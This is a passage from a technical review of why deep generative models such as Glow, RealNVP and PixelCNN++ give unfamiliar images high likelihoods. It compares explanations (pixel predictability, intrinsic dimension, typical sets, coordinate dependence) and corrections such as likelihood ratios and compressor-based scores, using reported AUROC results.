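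Two datasets in the table separate these explanations better. In the random-noise images, every value is drawn independently from the full range. In a single-colour image, one such value is drawn per colour channel and repeated across all pixels. Each pixel therefore has the same mean and variance in both datasets, yet the single-colour images have the highest average likelihood in the table and the noise images have the lowest. The likelihoods differ because pixels in a single-colour image can be predicted from one another, which the variance of separate pixels does not measure.

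### Flows learn to predict pixels from their neighbours

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the effect to the way flows process images. Glow and an earlier flow, RealNVP, consist largely of coupling layers. Each of these layers divides its input into two parts, often in a checkerboard pattern. It leaves one part, $x_{\text{id}}$, unchanged and uses it to transform the other part, $x_{\text{change}}$:

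$$y_{\text{change}} = \left(x_{\text{change}} + t(x_{\text{id}})\right) \cdot e^{s(x_{\text{id}})}$$

A neural network computes the shift $t$ and the log-scale $s$ for each pixel. The layer's volume term is the sum of the $s$ values, so large scales raise the likelihood. But they also magnify whatever remains of a pixel after the shift, and the Gaussian assigns low density to values far from zero. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood on balance only where $-t$ is close to the pixel's value. An image gets a high likelihood when half of its pixels predict the other half well.

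In most pictures, a pixel resembles its neighbours whatever the subject, and large areas of one colour make pixels especially easy to predict. A RealNVP model trained on clothing easily predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits. Accurate predictions allow large scales, which helps explain why Nalisnick and colleagues found that the volume term was so high for house numbers. In a constant-volume flow, accurate predictions instead raise the noise term by leaving values close to zero.

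Kirichenko and colleagues found a second mechanism by changing the checkerboard pattern so that each layer had to predict one half of the image from the other. The top half of a digit does not determine the bottom half, so the first layer predicted poorly. But later layers reproduced the missing half almost perfectly, even for digits, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer decoded it. This process does not depend on what the image shows, so it also works for unfamiliar images.

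If these mechanisms cause the effect, obstructing them should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues limited how much detail could pass through the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ by adding a narrow bottleneck. With a bottleneck of 50 or 10 values, a flow trained on clothing gave digits a much lower likelihood than clothing, reversing the usual order. The likelihood of the clothing stayed the same. For a flow trained on CelebA, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but house numbers still had a slightly higher likelihood than the CelebA images.

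Kirichenko and colleagues also trained RealNVP on embeddings from an image classifier instead of on pixels. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers rose from 0.06 to 0.73. They argue that high dimension alone cannot explain the failure on pixels, because the embeddings still had 1,792 values, more than half as many as the original images.

Flows are flexible enough to distinguish CIFAR-10 from house numbers. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained one to raise the likelihood of CIFAR-10 and lower that of house numbers, it separated the two clearly, though it gave CelebA faces about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10. Ordinary training does not explicitly lower the likelihood of other images, because it evaluates the density only at the training images. Kirichenko and colleagues also prove that, for any bounded density and any finite list of other images, a second density exists that has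 the same value at every training image and is as high as desired at the listed ones. The construction moves probability mass from elsewhere into tiny balls around the listed images. Both densities have the same training loss, so whether a model learns the one that detects OOD inputs depends on its architecture and training procedure.

Kirichenko and colleagues analyzed only flows with coupling layers in detail. They expect much of the analysis to extend to other flows, but they did not test this.

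### High density with almost no mass

A model trained on CIFAR-10 does not generate house numbers, even though it gives them a higher likelihood than photographs. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) explain this in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*. The probability of generating an image from some region depends on the region's mass, which is roughly its density times its volume, so a region with high density but a tiny volume can have almost no mass.

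They illustrate this with a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions, with centres far apart. The first represents the training data and holds a share $1-\delta$ of the mass. Its standard deviations in the three directions are $\sigma$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is very small, so it looks like a thin sheet. The second represents OOD data and holds the remaining share $\delta$. Its standard deviations are $\varepsilon$, $\sigma$ and $\varepsilon$, so it looks like a thin thread. The density at the centre of each is proportional to its mass divided by the product of its standard deviations:

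$$\frac{p_\theta(\text{thread})}{p_\theta(\text{sheet})} = \frac{\delta / (\varepsilon \cdot \sigma \cdot \varepsilon)}{(1-\delta)/(\sigma \cdot \sigma \cdot \varepsilon)} \approx \frac{\delta\,\sigma}{\varepsilon}$$

If $\sigma = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-7}$, the ratio is 10, so the density is about ten times higher at the centre of the thread than at the centre of the sheet. Yet only one sample in a million comes from the thread, because its volume is ten million times smaller. In general, the thread has the higher density whenever $\varepsilon < \sigma\delta$.

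The sheet extends in two directions and the thread in one. This number of directions is the local intrinsic dimension. For images, it is roughly the number of independent ways an image can vary while still resembling the data. The asymmetry arises because if OOD images had more directions of variation than the training data, a high density over them would cover a large volume and hold a lot of mass, so the model would generate them. Simpler images vary in fewer directions, so a high density over them can cover a small volume and hold little mass, and the model can rate them as likely without generating them.

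Kamkari and colleagues estimated the local dimension in trained models. For a flow trained on FashionMNIST, digits had a higher likelihood than clothing but a lower local dimension, as the explanation predicts. Digits also had a higher likelihood than the flow's own samples. Those samples come from the model's distribution, so this gap does not depend on a mismatch between that distribution and real clothing images.

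The geometry shows how a model can give an image a high density and still never generate it, but not why house numbers in particular get a high density. To explain that, Kamkari and colleagues rely on the finding that flows assign high density to local pixel patterns, which house numbers share with photographs.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Entropy measures the simplicity of a distribution, compressed size that of one image, and local intrinsic dimension that of the region around a point. The work on coupling layers adds that simplicity raises the likelihood because plain images have predictable pixels. Compression formats such as PNG exploit the same predictability, which is one reason compressed size tracks the likelihood so closely.

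In an ordinary flow, the volume term can raise the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs above that of the training data, but it is better not seen as the underlying cause, since the effect also occurs without it. Low pixel variance contributes in some cases, such as house numbers compared with photographs, but comparing noise with single-colour images shows that the correlation between pixels can matter far more.

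Researchers disagree about whether the two distributions overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem make their argument for distributions that cover the same inputs, while Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. The proposed causes also differ. If entropy is the main cause, even an excellent model could rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than its training data, whereas the experiments with coupling layers suggest that a different architecture could at least reduce the problem.

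### Where the effect still occurs

Better generative models have not removed the effect on images. Li and colleagues (2025) trained RealNVP models of several sizes on CelebA, and the models that assigned higher likelihood to faces were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) studied continuous normalizing flows, which transform an image gradually instead of through a fixed stack of layers. They still describe a complexity bias as inherent to likelihood-based detection, and found that these flows map OOD images to noise that is highly atypical in ways the likelihood does not capture.

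Kim and Yoon tested a residual flow, which does not use coupling layers. Its AUROC for house numbers was 0.026 after training on CIFAR-10, 0.028 after CIFAR-100 and 0.016 after CelebA, even lower than Glow's. So the effect on these pairs does not require coupling layers. But when the model was trained on clothing and tested on digits, the AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.13 for Glow. The digits were no more complex than in the Glow test, so simplicity alone does not guarantee a backwards ranking. The architecture may account for the difference, although Kim and Yoon also enlarged the images and copied them into three colour channels, which could have contributed.

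The effect can be rare outside images. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, scored anomalies by likelihood on 47 tabular datasets, where each input is a row of measurements or categories. They used NICE, an early and simple flow. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors they tried also fell below 0.5 there, so the dataset seems to be hard for any method. NICE's average AUROC over all 47 datasets was 0.858, higher than that of any other detector they tried.

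Kim and colleagues also propose a formal definition of the effect. A low AUROC counts only if most other detectors do better than the flow, and each of those does better by a clear margin. No tabular dataset met this definition. However, the definition is lenient toward the flow, because a single detector that barely beats it is enough for the result not to count as a failure. The simple count of AUROCs below 0.5 is stronger evidence.

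One reason they give is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of the 47 datasets have fewer than 100 features, so a difference in entropy per dimension has less room to add up. To test this on images, they used independent component analysis, which re-expresses an image as a chosen number of nearly independent values, and trained RealNVP on the result:

| Training data | OOD images | AUROC with 1,024 values | AUROC with 30 values |
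|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.862 |

Reducing the dimension weakened the effect but also made detection worse in the direction where likelihood already worked. The first three rankings were still backwards with only 30 values, so low dimension cannot fully explain why tables are easier.

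The other reason is that the columns of a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues used intrinsic dimension as an indirect measure of this. They cite an estimate of about 11 for CIFAR-10, less than 1% of the 3,072 values in each image. In four tabular datasets they list as examples, the intrinsic dimension was 39% to 81% of the number of features. When features are less closely related, a flow has fewer generic patterns to exploit in data it was not trained on.

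The same reasoning may explain why likelihood works better on embeddings than on pixels. On ten further datasets of image and text embeddings, the flow's AUROC ranged from 0.50 to 0.95. The lowest value, for film reviews, is no better than guessing, but the flow did not tend to rate unfamiliar inputs as more likely than familiar ones on any of the ten datasets.

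## Would a perfect model of the data solve the problem?

The models in the image experiments only approximate the distributions behind their training data, and researchers disagree about whether the true density would rank house numbers below photographs. Some think it might not, because the most likely inputs in high dimensions are not the ones that sampling normally produces. Others think it would, and blame the models' rankings on errors in the models. Still others think even the true density cannot determine which inputs are anomalous, because its values depend on the coordinates used to describe the data.

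### Typical samples are not the likeliest ones

Suppose a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a probability of about $3.2 \times 10^{-13}$. Any particular sequence with 75 heads is about 850 billion times less probable. But there are about $2.4 \times 10^{23}$ such sequences, so the chance of getting exactly 75 heads is about 9%. Anyone who sees 100 heads has good reason to suspect a different coin, even though no other sequence is more probable.

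Information theory captures this with the typical set. For $N$ independent draws from a distribution $p$ with entropy $H(p)$, it contains the sequences that satisfy

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(x_n) - H(p) \right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. When $N$ is large enough, a random sequence falls in this set with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. The entropy of the coin is 0.81 bits per toss. A run of heads has a negative log-probability of only 0.42 bits per toss, so it falls outside the set for any small $\varepsilon$.

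A single image can be treated in the same way if its values play the role of the tosses. The standard example is a Gaussian with independent values of variance 1, here with the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. At a distance $r$ from the centre, the log-density is

$$\log p(x) = -\frac{3072}{2}\ln(2\pi) - \frac{r^2}{2}$$

The average of $r^2$ is 3,072, so samples lie close to a radius of $\sqrt{3072}$, about 55.4. More than 99% of them are within 2 units of that radius. The log-density at the centre is $3072/2 = 1{,}536$ nats higher than at this radius, while the log-densities of samples have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats. Under Bishop's rule, the centre would be the most normal point, yet sampling practically never produces anything near it.

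In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) used a similar example to argue that a threshold on likelihood is the wrong test in high dimensions. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjectured that this explains the high likelihoods of unfamiliar images. An entirely black image had the highest density of any input tested on a model trained on FashionMNIST, but the model never generated one. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed checking whether an input belongs to the trained model's typical set. Later work applied the idea to the true data distribution, which makes it relevant to a perfect model.

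In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) offer evidence for this view. They fitted a multivariate Gaussian to CIFAR-10, and its likelihood detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.02, compared with 0.16 for PixelCNN++. The backwards ranking is therefore not peculiar to deep networks. But a Gaussian is a very poor model of photographs, so its failure is weak evidence about how the true density would rank images.

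Their other experiment used a known distribution. They trained a variational autoencoder on CIFAR-10, treated it as the true source of the data, and made outliers by setting half of its random code to zero, which moves the code towards the centre of its distribution. The true model assigned these outliers higher likelihood than its ordinary samples, so a perfect model can rank OOD inputs backwards. However, Wang and colleagues designed the outliers to be more likely, so the experiment doesn't show whether a perfect model of photographs would also assign higher likelihood to house numbers.

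### Do real images concentrate in a typical set?

Samples from a Gaussian concentrate in a thin shell because the log-density is a sum of many independent contributions. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and Wang and colleagues note that they know of concentration results only for certain classes of distribution, which do not cover many practical cases.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a model to estimate the log-density of 64 × 64 greyscale photographs. Across 50,000 test images, the highest and lowest densities differed by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. For a standard Gaussian with the same number of dimensions, the factor would be roughly $10^{170}$. The most likely photographs showed small objects on blank backgrounds, and the least likely were full of dense texture. Both kinds occur in the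 test set because low-density images occupy a correspondingly larger volume.

A narrow band around the average log-density would therefore exclude many ordinary photographs, and a band wide enough to include them would also include many unfamiliar images. This counts against treating photographs as a thin shell, but a region of high density can still hold little probability mass. The density estimates could also be wrong. Guth and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 100,000 images, and the models gave individual images nearly the same log-density. The range is therefore not due to the choice of training sample, though the two models could still share a bias.

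Choi and colleagues' own results fit the typical-set view poorly. If Glow had learned CIFAR-10 perfectly, it would map photographs to noise vectors with lengths near 55.4, but the average lengths for photographs, house numbers and celebrity faces ranged from 42 to 54. *SCOPED* (2025), which describes a detector based on diffusion models, still uses the Gaussian shell to explain why likelihood can fail.

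### No score works against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to estimation error. They first show that if a detector computes its score from a single input, and different inputs can share a score, then there is another distribution $Q$ against which it does no better than guessing. This holds even if the detector has access to the true training distribution $P$.

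The proof keeps the distribution of scores the same and changes which inputs produce them. Suppose $P$ generates A with probability 0.4 and B, C and D with probability 0.2 each. A different source, $Q$, generates A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Under both sources, $P$ assigns the input a probability of 0.4 in 40% of cases and 0.2 in the other 60%. A detector that uses this probability as its score flags inputs from $P$ and $Q$ at equal rates at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5. Measuring how far the log-probability is from its average doesn't help, because that distance also depends only on the probability $P$ assigns.

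Zhang and colleagues also give a continuous example. They take samples from a two-dimensional Gaussian and move each one onto a diagonal line without changing its distance from the centre. A scatter plot would clearly show the difference, but the densities under the original Gaussian have the same distribution as before.

The proposition rules out a score that can be trusted against every possible alternative, so a useful guarantee has to specify which unfamiliar inputs it covers. It does not show that one alternative defeats every score, so when one detector fails against $Q$, another may succeed. It also does not explain why the likelihood does much worse than guessing on house numbers.

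### Would the true density of a house number be zero?

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. If the true CIFAR-10 distribution gives images of house numbers a high density, those images must lie in its support. Zhang and colleagues argue that this has implausible consequences, for example that no detector could separate the two datasets without error.

Overlapping supports rule out perfect detection, but not detection that is good enough for any practical purpose. For example, the 3,072-dimensional Gaussian has the same support as a second Gaussian with the same centre but a tenth of the standard deviation. But samples from the first lie about 55.4 from the centre and samples from the second about 5.5, so a threshold on distance would almost never misclassify a sample.

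This also means that a wrong model can be a better detector than the true one. Zhang and colleagues treated a published Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a smaller model on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model needed 3.67 bits per dimension on new samples, compared with 3.45 for the true model, yet its AUROC for detecting celebrity faces was 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the true model.

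They count this against the typical-set view, but Li and colleagues see it as true of generative models in general. Modelling the training data is a different aim from telling them apart from other data. In one of their examples, a model that has correctly learned how often each breed occurs would rate a typical dog as 100 times more OOD-like than any cat, although both are in-distribution.

Zhang and colleagues also find the choice of the typical set arbitrary. If we take the typical set for the biased coin and replace one sequence that has 75% heads with the all-heads sequence, the new set is the same size and has slightly more probability mass. But a detector using it would accept the all-heads sequence and reject an ordinary one. The typical set's small size and nearly complete probability mass therefore can't explain why it should define what is normal. Its distinguishing property is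 that its members are almost equally probable, and it is unclear why that should matter for detection.

They find it more reasonable to assume that the supports are disjoint, because nobody would expect the CIFAR-10 distribution to produce a house number even after infinitely many draws. Every house number would then have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, so likelihood would detect all of them. They acknowledge that this assumption cannot be tested.

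### A small error is enough

If the true density is zero, it may seem surprising that good models get it so wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that the error can be tiny in terms of mass. Suppose the true distribution gives equal probability to a million inputs, and a model moves a little of that mass to a smaller set of inputs that never occur:

| Inputs that never occur | Mass moved to them | Average negative log-likelihood on real data (nats) |
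|---|---|---|
| None (perfect model) | 0 | 13.8155 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 13.8255 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 13.8165 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 13.8156 |

In the last three rows, the model assigns each input that never occurs a probability of one in a million, slightly more than it assigns each real input, so the AUROC of the likelihood is 0. Yet in the last row, only one sample in 10,000 would look wrong, and the loss on real data is almost the same as a perfect model's.

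This can explain the image results only if the OOD images occupy a much smaller region than the training images. Zhang and colleagues consider that plausible because far more pixel combinations produce a textured picture than a smooth one. Kamkari and colleagues' account of low-dimensional regions relies on a similar difference in volume.

Zhang and colleagues also found that PixelCNN++, like the flows Kirichenko and colleagues tested, can separate two datasets if its training includes both. Trained normally on FashionMNIST, it had an AUROC of 0.097 for handwritten digits. When the training also lowered the likelihood of digits, the AUROC rose to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of clothing images fell only from −1,550 to −1,562.

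### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh argue that even a perfect density model would not be enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A change of coordinates that stretches some regions and squeezes others multiplies the density at each point by the volume factor in the change-of-variables formula. This can change which inputs have low density, although each input still describes the same thing.

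Suppose a measurement $x$ between 0 and 1 has the density $p(x) = 2x$. The density is 0.2 at $x = 0.1$ and 1.8 at $x = 0.9$, so the smaller value looks more anomalous. We can replace $x$ with $u = x^2$, the probability of a measurement at or below $x$. This stretches the space around 0.9 by a factor of 1.8 and shrinks the space around 0.1 to a fifth of its size. The density of $u$ is 1 everywhere, and taking the square root of $u$ recovers the original measurement.

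The same construction works in many dimensions under mild conditions. Each value is replaced by its cumulative probability, given the values before it:

$$u_d = P(X_d \le x_d \mid x_1, \dots, x_{d-1})$$

The new values are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 1. Every point in the cube has a density of 1, so a density threshold can no longer separate inputs. The typicality test fails as well, because the entropy is 0 and so is the log-density at every point, which makes every point perfectly typical.

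Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of coordinates can turn almost any continuous positive score into the density, so it can reverse the original ranking as well as erase it. They also prove that, in two or more dimensions, a transformation can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Mapping the training data to a perfect Gaussian therefore does not determine which inputs a flow places near the centre.

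### Should a detector ignore the choice of coordinates?

The argument depends on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh state explicitly. With unlimited data and model capacity, an anomaly detector should give the same answer under any continuous, invertible change of representation. They compare this to an ideal classifier, which gives a picture of a cat the same label whether the picture is stored as pixel values or in another format that preserves all the information.

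Changes of scale show why this is attractive. Suppose the logarithm of a sound's intensity follows a standard normal distribution. On the logarithmic scale, the density is higher at an intensity of 1 than at 0.37, but on the original scale it is about 1.6 times as high at 0.37 as at 1. Both scales are valid, so it would be odd for the choice between them to decide which sound is more anomalous. Images raise the same issue, because cameras and processing software apply their own transformations to brightness.

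But the principle is more convincing as an objection to treating density as free of assumptions than as a requirement for every practical detector. Pixel values carry information about which images are similar, while the uniform coordinates can place similar images far apart. A detector may reasonably use that information, and Bishop's rule does so implicitly by treating novel inputs as evenly spread over the chosen space. Le Lan and Dinh recommend stating prior knowledge openly, for example by comparing two densities, since the volume factors cancel in their ratio.

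Zhang and colleagues reply that no change of coordinates can move an input into the support of the training distribution. If house numbers have zero density in one representation, they have zero density in every representation, and a perfect model still detects them. Le Lan and Dinh respond that adding even a little Gaussian noise to the photographs would give every possible image some density.

That response refutes the claim that the density is exactly zero, but the detector may still work. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one brightness level, and a house-number image has a root-mean-square difference of at least 30 levels per value from every possible photograph. The noise term then lowers the image's log-density by about $3072 \times 30^2 / 2$, or 1.4 million nats. The supports overlap, but the image would still rank as extremely unlikely under the true density in pixel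 coordinates.

### What carries over to text

A language model assigns probability mass instead of density. Replacing each token with a different number, or compressing the text without loss, therefore relabels each text without changing its probability, because there is no change in volume to account for. Perplexity still changes with the tokenizer, however. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their construction does not apply directly to discrete inputs.

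They describe a similar problem in deciding which inputs count as distinct, such as when text is tokenized or words are reduced to their dictionary forms. Suppose 2% of the messages to a company ask about a late delivery, in 100 equally common wordings, and 0.1% are an automatic notice that always has the same wording. Each wording of the question has a probability of 0.02%, so the notice is five times as probable as any of them. Grouping the messages by meaning would instead make the question 20 times as probable as the notice.

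The impossibility result covers discrete distributions, and we can straightforwardly infer that it extends to perplexity. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, but a perplexity stored as a 32-bit number has at most about 4.3 billion values, so huge numbers of texts must share a perplexity. A source could produce only one text for each perplexity value, as often as that value occurs in normal text. Perplexity could not distinguish this source from the normal one, even if the language model were perfect.

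The assumption of disjoint supports is harder to defend for text than for house numbers and photographs. Almost any string could be quoted somewhere on the web, so a perfect model of web text would rarely assign a string a probability of exactly zero. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow source, such as log messages generated from fixed templates. The typical-set argument has firmer support for text, at least for text that a model generates itself. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* that the log-perplexity of a long generated text approaches the average entropy of the model's token distributions.

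### What evidence could separate the explanations?

If estimation error explains the high likelihood of house numbers, that likelihood should fall as models approach the true distribution of photographs, but it should stay high if house numbers really have a high density under that distribution. Measuring the likelihood of held-out photographs can't distinguish these explanations, because a model with an almost perfect loss can still score every OOD input as more likely than the photographs. Li and colleagues' finding that higher-likelihood models were not consistently better detectors is therefore inconclusive.

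Comparing different kinds of model is more informative. Nalisnick and colleagues found that a Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave CIFAR images almost the same distribution of likelihoods as faces, while the two distributions overlapped less for PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder. If all three models were close to the true density in pixel coordinates, they should give CIFAR images similar densities. The differences suggest that at least some of the models are wrong outside the training data, but not that a correct model would give CIFAR images a density of zero.

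Testing the typicality score does not show which explanation is right either. The score can succeed because unfamiliar images lie in a high-density region of the true distribution, or because the model mistakenly gives them unusually high likelihoods. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation. The coordinate argument does not predict whether the score will succeed on a particular pair of datasets. It is a mathematical result about what density can guarantee, and it holds whichever of the other explanations is right.

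Experiments with a known source, like the one by Wang and colleagues, can show how the true density behaves, but only for artificial data. For real photographs, probability mass is much easier to estimate from samples than density. If 50,000 random photographs include no house numbers, then house numbers almost certainly make up less than 0.01% of the distribution. The typical-set view and the estimation-error view both predict such a small share, but they differ on the density of house-number images, which can't be checked because the sample contains none.

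## How can the likelihood be corrected, and what does each correction assume?

Most corrections compare an input's likelihood with a second quantity that should capture whatever makes the likelihood misleading. That quantity can be another model's likelihood, the input's compressed file size or the average likelihood of the training data. Each choice assumes something about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones, and a correction tends to fail when its assumption is false.

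### Subtracting a background model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that every input has a background part $x_B$, which reflects general statistics, and a semantic part $x_S$, which contains the patterns specific to the training data. If the two parts are independent, $p(x) = p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$, and an easily predicted background can give an unfamiliar input a high likelihood. Nobody knows in advance which positions belong to which part. Ren and colleagues therefore train a second model of the same design on damaged copies of the training data. They pick each position with probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, and replace its value with a random one. The damage should destroy the semantic patterns but leave the background statistics mostly intact. With the sign chosen so that higher means more likely to be OOD, the score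 is

$$S(x) = \log p_{\text{background}}(x) - \log p_\theta(x)$$

If both models predict the background equally well, it cancels. These invented negative log-likelihoods, in nats, show the effect on two DNA sequences:

| Sequence | Main model | Background model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 270 + 50 = 320 | 270 + 68 = 338 | −18 |
| Unfamiliar | 240 + 70 = 310 | 240 + 68 = 308 | 2 |

The main model alone assigns a higher likelihood to the unfamiliar sequence than to the familiar one, because the unfamiliar sequence's background is easier to predict. The difference between the two models' scores ranks the two sequences correctly.

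Ren and colleagues designed the method for identifying bacteria from DNA, where classifiers regularly receive sequences from species that were uncatalogued when they were trained. Their training data came from ten genera (groups of related species) discovered before 2011, and their OOD test data from 60 genera discovered after 2016. All the DNA was cut into sequences of 250 letters. The likelihood of an autoregressive model detected the new genera with an AUROC of 0.626. This likelihood depended heavily on a sequence's GC-content, the percentage of its letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and does not identify a genus by itself. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content and raised the AUROC to 0.732, or to 0.755 when Ren and colleagues also penalised large weights in the background model. An ensemble of 20 classifiers, which needs labelled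 data, reached 0.695. The ratio was the best method they tested, but at an AUROC of 0.755 it still wrongly ranks about one in four pairs of sequences, where each pair has one sequence from a training genus and one from a new genus.

The gains on images were much larger. With PixelCNN++ trained on clothing, the AUROC for handwritten digits rose from 0.089 to 0.994. With training on CIFAR-10 photographs, the AUROC for house numbers rose from 0.095 to 0.930. In the clothing experiment, the background is literally the black area around the object. The share of black pixels had a correlation of 0.85 with the log-likelihood. Maps of each pixel's contribution showed that the ratio shifted the weight from the black area to the object.

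### A compressor as the background model

Serrà and colleagues correct for the complexity of an image without training a second model. They take their measure of complexity, the compressed size per value $L(x)$, and subtract it from the model's bits per dimension:

$$S(x) = -\frac{1}{d}\log_2 p_\theta(x) - L(x)$$

A simple image takes few bits to encode under both the model and the compressor, so its simplicity alone no longer makes it look normal.

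This is also a likelihood ratio. A lossless compressor must give different images different codes, and an image with a code of $k$ bits can be assigned the probability $2^{-k}$. For codes that a decoder can tell apart without separators, these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the compressor acts as a probability model $p_0(x) = 2^{-d\,L(x)}$. Substituting this into the score gives

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{d}\log_2 \frac{p_0(x)}{p_\theta(x)}$$

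The compressor is a general model of images that replaces Ren and colleagues' background model, which is specific to the training data. A score above 0 means that the compressor encodes the image in fewer bits than the trained model does. Zero is therefore a natural threshold, although Serrà and colleagues used the score only for ranking.

They trained Glow and PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 and used FLIF, a modern image format, as the compressor:

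| OOD images | Glow likelihood | Glow, corrected | PixelCNN++, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.083 | 0.950 | 0.929 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 | 0.870 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.621 | 0.863 | 0.776 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.736 | 0.535 |

The correction nearly solves the cases where simplicity had reversed the ranking. It helps much less with CIFAR-100, whose photographs are about as complex as those in CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, it distinguishes the two datasets barely better than guessing.

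The choice of compressor can greatly affect the result. For Glow trained on clothing and tested on digits, the corrected AUROC was 0.997 with FLIF, 0.841 with PNG and 0.493 with JPEG2000. Serrà and colleagues also suggest that larger generative models give better results, but this evidence is unclear. For house numbers, their paper reports two different AUROCs, 0.950 and 0.787, for what appears to be the same combination of their largest Glow model and PNG. The 0.950 figure matches their result for FLIF, so at least part of the apparent gain may come from a different compressor.

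### What a ratio removes and what it keeps

The identity behind the entropy explanation shows why ratios help. The average log-likelihood of OOD data from a distribution $Q$ is $-\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - H(Q)$. Writing the same expression for the background model $p_0$ and subtracting gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[S(x)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_\theta) - \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p_0)$$

up to the factor $1/d$ in the compressor's case. The entropy has cancelled, so low entropy alone can no longer make unfamiliar data look normal. What remains is how much worse the main model fits the data than the background model does. This difference has to be larger for OOD data than for the training data, and nothing guarantees that it will be. A background model that fits the unfamiliar data badly makes them look normal again.

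How well each correction works also depends on the type of generative model. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) applied both corrections to variational autoencoders (VAEs). With a VAE trained on CIFAR-10, the ratio with a background model had an AUROC of 0.265 for house numbers. The compressor-based score, using PNG, had an AUROC of 0.912 for house numbers but 0.032 for random noise, which the likelihood alone detected perfectly. A VAE's likelihoods vary less between datasets than Glow's do. On average, noise took 1.86 more bits per dimension than photographs under the VAE, compared with 5.33 more under Glow. Noise is also nearly incompressible, so subtracting its compressed size more than cancelled the difference in likelihood.

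### A second threshold, on intrinsic dimension

Kamkari and colleagues keep the likelihood as it is and add a separate check. On their explanation, unfamiliar images with a high likelihood lie in regions that hold almost no probability mass because they extend in few directions. They therefore flag an input if

$$\log p_\theta(x) < \psi_L \quad \text{or} \quad \mathrm{LID}_\theta(x) < \psi_{\mathrm{LID}}$$

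where $\mathrm{LID}_\theta(x)$ is the model's local intrinsic dimension at $x$, and the two values of $\psi$ are thresholds.

In a flow, they estimate this dimension from the matrix of derivatives of the image with respect to the noise. Each singular value of that matrix measures how much the flow stretches the noise in one direction, and the estimated dimension is the number of singular values above a cut-off $\tau$. They choose $\tau$ without OOD data, by making the estimates for training images agree with a standard estimate based on each image's nearest neighbours.

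Using the same trained flow for every method, they obtained these AUROCs:

| Training data | OOD images | Likelihood | Background ratio | Compressor | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.666 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.299 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.396 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 1.000 |
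| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.099 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

In the last two rows, the unfamiliar images are the more complex ones, so the likelihood already detects them without correction. Papers often leave such pairs out. Both ratios made detection worse on these pairs. The AUROC of 0.099 means the main model usually outperformed the background model by a wider margin on faces than on the house numbers it was trained on. Kamkari and colleagues conclude that these corrections "overfit" to the known failures.

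Kamkari and colleagues' own method avoids this loss partly because of how they measure its performance. A detector with two thresholds can reach the same false positive rate in many ways, for instance by letting the likelihood check produce all the false positives or by splitting them between the two checks. For each false positive rate, they plot the best detection rate that any pair of thresholds achieves. Setting the dimension threshold to zero recovers the plain likelihood, so their AUROC can't be lower than the likelihood's. But finding the best pair for a particular OOD dataset requires examples from that dataset. An operator without them has to fix both thresholds in advance and may do worse than the results in the table.

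### Typicality needs batches

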